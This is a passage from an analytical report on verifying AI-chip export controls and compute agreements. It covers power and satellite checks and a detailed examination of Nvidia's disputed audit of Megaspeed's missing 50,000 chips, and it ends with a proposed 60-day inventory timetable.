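The test also applies to the roughly $2 billion of servers that the indictment does not explicitly place in China. If they stayed in Southeast Asia and are running, they need about 87 megawatts of power. An investigator can ask OBON for the site's address and electricity contract, then check them with the landlord and the power company.

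If OBON can't produce them, the servers are probably not where it said they were, but the calculation doesn't show where they went. Besides suggesting that declared hardware is missing when a site has too little power, a power check can suggest that a site contains something undeclared when it has too much. Inspectors in Iraq found such a site at Tarmiya, which Iraq had declared as a transformer factory. Thorne writes that it had far more electrical capacity than such a factory would need, and it turned out to be an enrichment plant.

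### Satellite images and electricity use

Satellite images can help with both problems. FAS's *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* lists the main signs of a large data centre as a big building with a flat or gently sloping roof, rows of backup generators, a substation and cooling equipment. A similar building with only trucks and loading areas around it is probably a warehouse. Some images are free, and others cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre, far less than sending an inspector.

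The power and cooling equipment limits how much hardware a site can run. If the equipment can support 20 megawatts, the site can't be running more than about 9,200 Blackwell GPUs, under the same assumptions as before, though it could be storing many more. This estimate is rough because some cooling equipment and substations are indoors.

FAS examined sites in the United Arab Emirates and Memphis and found that construction visible in the images did not always match what the companies had announced. Such images could also help enforce export controls. If a buyer says that its servers are in a new data centre but the image shows an unfinished shell, officials can tell that something is wrong without visiting the site.

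Satellite images can't show which chips are inside a data centre or who owns them. Epoch AI, which uses such images to map data centres, acknowledges that even a perfect analysis of a site might not reveal who uses it, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. A Malaysian data centre that holds its own racks looks the same from above as one that holds a tenant's diverted racks.

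Small sites are also hard to recognise. FAS concentrates on data centres of at least 50 to 100 megawatts, because smaller ones may be in ordinary city buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten put the limit of reliable detection at about 10 megawatts. With the same allowance for cooling, 10 megawatts could power roughly 6,200 H100s or 64 GB200 racks, and the racks would have nearly twice the computing power of the H100s. As chips become more efficient, a site can therefore hold more computing power and stay below the limit. A company that spread 100 racks over ten buildings would need only about 1.6 megawatts at each.

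A power company might still notice a new customer using 1.6 megawatts day and night. Many factories and ordinary data centres do the same, so this would justify asking the customer questions but would not prove that it had diverted chips. A foreign investigator would also need the power company's cooperation, and the company's meters would not record electricity generated on site.

Outside the declared sites, rack-scale systems are easier to find than separate chips because the owner may have to alter a building to supply enough power and cooling for even one NVL72. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests using information from suppliers, since data centres need many specialised components besides chips. For example, the company that sold the cooling equipment may know about a rack even if satellite images could not reveal it.

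An eight-GPU server fits into an ordinary server room much more easily than a rack-scale system does, and a few cards leave almost no physical trace. If the two H200s at Northwestern Polytechnical use 700 watts each, they need about as much power as an electric kettle. An investigator would not have found them through satellite images or electricity readings, but the university published the purchase on its website.

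### When the host government may be hiding the hardware

In export control, the suspect is usually a company, and the host country's government may be willing to help. Avellar suggests that the same checks could serve as a trial for future international agreements on AI, which might limit the largest training projects or require countries to let others monitor them. Under such an agreement, the government itself might be hiding hardware, and it could withhold electricity records, remove purchase notices from public websites, turn inspectors away and threaten informants.

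*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) lists methods that one country can use without another's permission, including satellite images, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence. A hostile government would find satellites the hardest to interfere with, but they can detect only large sites. The other methods would be less reliable against such a government because they depend on people or records it could influence.

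Scher and Thiergart therefore recommend tracking chips and their supply chain instead of relying on a search for secret data centres. They assume that well-resourced governments will try to cheat, and they point out that several smaller data centres can increasingly train a model together, so a government would not need one large, visible site. Monitoring might have to cover even groups of about 5,000 chips.

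*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, makes a similar case for supply-chain records, because even a classified government project probably bought its chips through traceable channels at some point. The argument is persuasive for Nvidia chips but much less so for chips that a country makes itself, because foreign sales records don't cover them and inspectors would need access to the factories.

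Koopmanschap and Barten think monitoring production is feasible, because only a few companies make the most advanced chips, their memory and the machines used to make them. If every new chip went to a monitored site, inspectors would only have to search for chips that existed before the agreement began. Today's smuggled chips would be among the hardest of those to find. Epoch AI's estimate of 660,000 diverted H100-equivalents is therefore also a rough guide to how much hardware could be missing from the first declarations.

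Koopmanschap and Barten find that eight proposals for AI agreements focus more on monitoring known sites than on finding hidden ones. They expect the search for hidden hardware to be the first part of verification to fail as breaking an agreement comes to require less computing power. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) is more optimistic about monitoring data centres, which it thinks could become possible within a few years if governments make a serious effort. One scheme it describes would put special verification hardware in data centres, but that hardware can monitor only the sites where it is installed.

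*Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes inspections of suspected sites and a practice from nuclear safeguards called design information verification. Inspectors would compare a data centre's plans with the finished building to check for hidden rooms. They could also compare its power and cooling with the number of racks declared. If a building had enough power and cooling for 150 racks but only 100 were declared, it would deserve a closer look, though the owner might be planning to expand. Splitting hardware among small sites would weaken these methods, but according to the paper, whistleblowers and chain-of-custody checks should remain useful.

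An agreement would also have to let inspectors enter undeclared sites. In 1993 the IAEA asked to see two more sites in North Korea because the country's declaration did not match the agency's findings. North Korea refused, and the IAEA's governing board reported it to the UN Security Council. The refusal didn't prove what was at the sites, but it showed other governments that they could not rely on the declaration.

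Inspectors would need to get in quickly. In Iraq, officials kept one team out of a military camp for three days, and by then the magnets were gone. The inspectors arrived at the next camp without warning, and two of them climbed a water tower and saw a convoy leaving by the back exit. Moving that equipment took nearly a hundred heavy vehicles, but the 1,800 compute trays from 100 NVL72 racks weigh about 52 tonnes and would fit in a handful of lorries. Inspectors would therefore need to watch every exit while they argued about access.

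## When the count does not match: the Megaspeed audit

The largest public example of inspectors finding fewer chips than they expected is Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company that rented Nvidia hardware to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. Megaspeed reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025. Late in 2025 Nvidia audited the company at the US government's request. It found about 86,000 of the chips but not the other 50,000, according to Grunewald.

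At Megaspeed's average import price of about $34,000 per chip, the 50,000 missing chips cost $1.7 billion. They would fill 6,250 eight-GPU servers, which would weigh nearly 900 tonnes in total if each weighed as much as a DGX B200. Megaspeed categorically denies smuggling. Nvidia later said it had accounted for nearly all the chips, but it did not say how many it found on its later visits.

### What happened before and after the audit

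The US Commerce Department had already opened a case in 2024, and in May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, according to the *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026). In June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents visited the company with Singaporean officials.

The June visit probably did not include a count of the hardware. *Singapore's Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (Singapore Ministry of Home Affairs, 2026) reports that the servers under investigation had gone through Singapore to Malaysia without entering the Singapore market. *New York Times* reporters who went to Megaspeed's Singapore office that year found only two employees there. BIS has not published what its agents checked, so the visit can't support either side's figures.

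In mid-November 2025, Nvidia told Bloomberg that its inventory checks had found everything where it should be (Stanciuc, 2026, *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*). In December it said it had checked more warehouses and found the missing hardware there. It later said it had identified "substantially" all of the chips, and Huang has said that Nvidia "counted every one".

These statements are hard to reconcile, because if everything was in place in November, Nvidia should not have had missing hardware to find in December. "Substantially all" is also a weaker claim than "every one". If 1% were still missing, that would be 1,360 chips, worth about $46 million.

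Nvidia told US officials that it had visited eight data-centre operators. Two of them said they did not have Megaspeed's servers. Nvidia declined to comment on this to Bloomberg. An operator might not recognise Megaspeed's name if the company rented space through a subsidiary, and the servers could have been moved after Nvidia's visit. Nvidia's list of visits could also have been wrong, or somebody could have shown its staff another company's machines. The lease and visitor log for each building should resolve most of these questions.

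Megaspeed also kept receiving hardware. Nvidia says it banned all sales and shipments to Megaspeed in June 2025, though the Commerce Department has since allowed Nvidia to send parts and replacements. But according to Malaysian trade records, Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 GB300 chips, worth about $787 million, in November 2025. That is far too many to be replacements, since at the failure rate in the supercomputing study, Megaspeed would need to replace only about 610 of its 136,000 GPUs a year. More plausibly, another company supplied them, perhaps a server builder that had bought the chips before the ban.

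In the same month, Nvidia told Bloomberg that it had asked the US government whether it needed to cut off Megaspeed, and that the government had said no. That statement is compatible with a voluntary ban, but it gave readers no reason to think Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed five months earlier. A year later, Megaspeed was still an official Nvidia Cloud Partner.

The GB300 shipment should be the easiest part of Megaspeed's stock to find. Its 17,544 GPUs would fill 243 NVL72 racks, with 48 left over, enough for 12 compute trays. If the racks are running, they draw about 33 megawatts at Lenovo's rating, so a landlord and a power company must know about them. In ordinary eight-GPU servers, the same number of GPUs would be spread across 2,193 separate machines.

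On 12 November 2026 Megaspeed said it had hired a US law firm to inventory all its GPUs, according to Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026). A good inventory would be very useful, but it can only show where the chips are now. Megaspeed's largest landlord has dropped it as a tenant, so some of the hardware may have moved since Nvidia's audit or have to move soon. The law firm would need dated records of each move to work out where those chips were in 2025.

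### Were the chips missing, or was the list too short?

The reports describe the 50,000 chips differently. Grunewald says Nvidia looked for them and could not find them. In Stanciuc's account of Bloomberg's reporting, Nvidia gave US officials a count of the chips sold to Megaspeed through hardware partners, and that count was 50,000 too low.

If Nvidia's count of sales was too low, its list of chips to check was incomplete. Nvidia could have known of only 86,000 chips, found all of them, and honestly said in November that everything was where it should be. Its staff would not have looked for the other 50,000 because those chips were not on the list. This would explain the statement better than the idea that Nvidia knew 50,000 chips were missing and said nothing. But it would raise doubts about how well Nvidia knows its own supply chain, since its figures would have omitted more than a third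 of a major customer's chips.

It is unclear which account is right, or whether both are partly right. Nvidia could clear this up by publishing how many chips were on its list when the audit began and how many it added later.

Import records are a useful second list, but they can count the same chip twice. If Megaspeed imported an eight-chip server into Indonesia and later moved it to Malaysia, the same chips could appear in both countries' records. Double counting could explain the whole gap only if Megaspeed actually had 86,000 chips and had imported 50,000 of them (58%) twice. That seems unlikely, although a smaller overlap is quite possible.

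Timing could also explain part of the gap. The import total runs to the end of November 2025. If Nvidia finished its first checks before the GB300s arrived, those 17,544 chips could account for 35% of the gap even if no one had moved any chips. Nvidia has not publicly offered this explanation, and it would still leave about 32,500 chips unaccounted for.

### What "counted every one" would have to mean

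A count of 136,000 chips could come from counting cartons, reading labels on servers, or having each chip sign a random number. Signatures would be the strongest evidence. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software can verify chips' identities, but the company has not said that it did so at Megaspeed.

| What a reader would need to know | What is public |
|---|---|
| Whether Nvidia counted boxes, servers, racks or chips that proved their identity | Nvidia gives totals in chips but has not explained how it identified them |
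| Whether the count took place on one date | Nvidia described checks in November 2025 and further warehouse visits in December |
| Whose list Nvidia used | It had a count of sales through partners; it has not published the list or said whether it included serial numbers |
| Which buildings it visited | It named eight operators to US officials, two of which say they had no Megaspeed hardware; the warehouses are unnamed |
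| How many chips it found | About 86,000 at first; no figure for the later warehouse visits |
| Who did the counting | Nvidia, which supplied the chips |

Checking on several dates is a serious weakness if the inspectors counted servers without recording serial numbers. Suppose Megaspeed had 3,125 servers in one warehouse and moved them to another before the next visit. The inspectors would count them twice, for a total of 6,250, and the extra 25,000 chips would close half the gap. There is no public evidence that this happened. Recording serial numbers would reveal any double counting, because the same numbers would appear twice.

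The missing chips reportedly turned up in warehouses, where it is hardest to confirm what is inside a box. The alleged replicas in the Super Micro case were also in storage. That is a good reason to ask whether anyone switched the Megaspeed machines on, though it isn't evidence against the company. At five minutes per server, one team would need about 65 working days to find and scan all 6,250. At half an hour per server, testing them all would take about 390. Ten teams could scan everything in a week and a half, but testing everything would take them nearly two months. Scanning every server and testing a random sample would be more sensible.

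Nvidia had a conflict of interest when it audited its own customer. Megaspeed's planned inventory has a similar problem because Megaspeed is paying for it. A law firm may be good at collecting records and interviewing staff, but it will need technical help to recognise a genuine GPU. Communications between a company and its lawyers are often confidential too, so Megaspeed may be able to keep an unfavourable result private. The inventory would be much more convincing if BIS supplied the list, an outside inspector chose the sample, and Megaspeed agreed in advance to publish the totals.

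### Ten serial numbers would have been enough

A small sample would have revealed a gap this large. If 50,000 of 136,000 chips were absent, each serial number drawn at random from a complete list would have about a 63% chance of belonging to a chip that was present. The chance that all ten chips in a sample were present would be:

(86,000 ÷ 136,000)^10 ≈ 0.01

So ten serial numbers would miss the gap only about 1% of the time. With 20, the chance would be about one in 10,000.

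An auditor with a complete list and access to any building on it could therefore have learned within a day or two that something was badly wrong. More checks would not have helped if the list left out the 50,000 chips. The difficulty at Megaspeed was getting access and records rather than choosing a large enough sample.

Checking Nvidia's later claim would take more work but would still be practical. A random sample of 300 chips with none missing would be good support for "substantially all", though only a complete check could support "every one".

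### Possible explanations for the shortfall

A shortfall can have several causes. Some chips might have been in storage, others resold, and others smuggled. Investigators therefore need to account for each chip by serial number. Otherwise, a true explanation for 20,000 chips can make people stop asking about the remaining 30,000.

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it | Evidence against it |
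|---|---|---|
| In storage | Dated warehouse receipts, and servers that work when an inspector chooses which to test | No lease or insurance for such valuable equipment |
| Arrived after the count | Customs entries and delivery records from after the count | The same serial numbers in earlier delivery records |
| Moved to another Megaspeed site | Freight records and the chips at the new address | The new site's operator has no record of them |
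| Counted twice in import data | The same serial numbers in two countries' records | A different serial number for every chip |
| Resold | An invoice, a payment and a buyer who can show the chips | A buyer with no premises or no record of the sale |
| Smuggled | Serial numbers found in China, or freight records leading there | The same chips responding from Malaysia today |

The storage explanation is plausible if Megaspeed was waiting for data-centre space, and it should be one of the easiest to prove. A company with $1.7 billion of equipment in warehouses would normally insure it, and the insurer would want to know where it was stored. If the servers were later installed and are now running, they need about 80 megawatts of power, including cooling.

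Resale and smuggling are harder to tell apart, because a legitimate buyer could have sent the chips on to China without telling Megaspeed. An invoice proves only that Megaspeed sold the chips. The investigator still has to visit the buyer and, if that buyer has resold the chips, visit the next buyer as well.

The strongest evidence of smuggling would be a serial number found in China that matches one from Megaspeed's stock. Nobody has yet publicly shown that the GB300 rack in Shanghai came from Megaspeed.

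### What Huang said in December

Huang answered questions from House lawmakers under oath for nearly 11 hours on 1 December 2026. He put Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed at "a few billion dollars" and said he believed the company had complied with all export control laws (Stanciuc, 2026, *Jensen Huang transcript shows ‘a willful blindness’, House chairs say*). His estimate is too rough to help reconcile the count. At $34,000 per chip, the difference between $3 billion and $5 billion is about 59,000 chips, more than the number missing from the audit.

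He also said "I do not recall" 138 times. The two committee chairs who released the transcript accused him of "a willful blindness" to his role in national security. Somebody at Nvidia should be able to produce figures for how many servers were in each warehouse, even though it would be unreasonable to expect a chief executive to remember them.

Two days later, Huang told senators that Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips. That is weaker than saying Nvidia had proved that no chips were missing, and it could be true even if the audit was poor.

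The audit's working papers would be more useful than further testimony from Huang. In *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026), the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, said he would demand that Nvidia preserve all documents on the matters under investigation. The most important documents are the starting list, the serial numbers recorded at each site, the dated photographs and the names of the people who counted. With those, another auditor could repeat part of the work and decide whether the claim to have "counted every one" was justified.

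### Where the investigations stand

On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department moved to add Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List. BIS cited a "significant risk" that the companies were or would become involved in diversion. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) points out that the rule does not say any diversion took place. *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026) reports that Megaspeed had previously said it followed all applicable US and local laws.

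The listing will also complicate later counts. BIS will now refuse licences to supply Megaspeed by default. If the company can't get replacement parts, more of its GPUs will stop responding to network checks simply because they are broken. An auditor will have to see the failed hardware before accepting that explanation.

The first criminal charge connected to Megaspeed came on 8 December, when prosecutors added Shuwei "Sam" Shao, the head of a Chinese electronics company, to the Super Micro case alongside Liaw and Chang. Prosecutors allege that Shao worked on Megaspeed's behalf, financed purchases of Nvidia servers and helped arrange their shipment to China. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) alleges that the defendants diverted technology "on behalf of Megaspeed and its customers". Megaspeed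 is not a defendant, and prosecutors have not charged its former chief executive, Alice Huang.

Prosecutors also allege that Liaw told a broker to use a Japanese front company to buy more than 1,000 servers and ship them to Megaspeed (Farrell, 2026, *DOJ links Megaspeed to multibillion-dollar Nvidia-chip smuggling scheme*). At eight GPUs each, the servers would hold more than 8,000 GPUs, about 16% of the number missing from the audit. It is unclear whether these GPUs were among the missing ones. If the allegation is true, the seller's records might list the Japanese company as the buyer, in which case searching them for "Megaspeed" would not find the servers. That is another reason to combine sales records with import records. In response to the indictment, Nvidia said it was cooperating with the US government.

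Singapore has been investigating Megaspeed since February 2025 over possible false declarations in server purchases. In February 2026, the police found insufficient evidence that Alice Huang had committed an offence over those declarations. However, they concluded that she had knowingly given them inaccurate information about her role in the company, and issued a warning. AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026) reports that investigations into Megaspeed and six other people continue, and that Prime Minister Lawrence Wong confirmed after the US listing that Singapore would keep investigating the company.

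The Singapore police could not tell from declarations made in Singapore whether servers had gone from Malaysia to another country, so they asked for records from abroad. According to Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs, Super Micro gave limited cooperation, and US authorities provided little help despite repeated requests since July 2025. If that is right, American and Singaporean investigators spent more than a year on the same company without fully sharing the records needed to trace its servers.

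Malaysia is investigating whether a Megaspeed subsidiary re-exported hardware it had imported, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. This investigation may be the most useful one for finding the chips, because Malaysian officials can enter the warehouses and examine the export records.

### A timetable for closing a discrepancy

More than a year after Nvidia's audit, there is still no public account of where the 50,000 chips were. A delay that long makes a discrepancy much harder to resolve, because camera footage gets deleted, staff leave and hardware moves. A company with Megaspeed's resources should be able to resolve most of a gap this size in 60 days:

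1. **Within 24 hours,** BIS sets a reference date for the count and asks suppliers to pause deliveries. The owner keeps the hardware where it is and saves its records and camera footage. If something has to move, an inspector seals it first and records the new address.
2. **Within 48 hours,** an inspector draws 20 serial numbers from the best available list and asks to see those chips, by live video if nobody can travel in time.
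3. **Within seven days,** Nvidia, the server builders and the resellers provide the serial numbers of everything they sold to the owner, directly or through others. BIS combines their lists with import records and removes duplicates. The owner gives an address and status for every item.
4. **Within 14 days,** teams visit all the data centres and warehouses on the same day. They count cabinets, tray fronts and servers, scan the serial numbers of boxed equipment and seal it. Running GPUs prove their identities over the network that day.
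5. **Within 30 days,** the owner provides evidence for everything that has left. Buyers, repairers and freight companies confirm it separately, and inspectors visit any buyer who received a large number of chips.
6. **Within 45 days,** inspectors test 300 items drawn at random from the combined list, including boxed servers. They investigate every failure before accepting a repair or a typing error as the cause.
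7. **On day 60,** BIS closes the case or refers the remaining chips to criminal investigators, and publishes the totals.

Inspectors would need access to foreign sites, so an exporter should make the owner agree to these deadlines in the sales contract. BIS could also make them a licence condition. An owner may have a good reason to miss a deadline, such as a court order or a flooded warehouse, but deliveries should stay on hold during any extension. At Megaspeed, another 17,544 chips arrived in the month that Nvidia was answering questions about its inventory checks.

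If there is evidence of a crime, BIS should bring in criminal investigators immediately and let them decide what to tell the owner. Asking the owner for 20 serial numbers first could prompt a smuggler to destroy the records.

Inspectors can't test the GPUs in a crated NVL72, so they should list all 72 as "sealed, not tested" until someone installs the rack. The owner should give an installation date, and an inspector should return soon after that date to check the chips.

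The published totals should separate chips with verified identities, chips that inspectors saw but could not test, chips that left with confirmed paperwork, and chips that are still missing. If 2,000 chips are missing on day 60, BIS should report that number and give the chips' serial numbers to Nvidia and the server builders, who can alert investigators if anyone asks to have one repaired.
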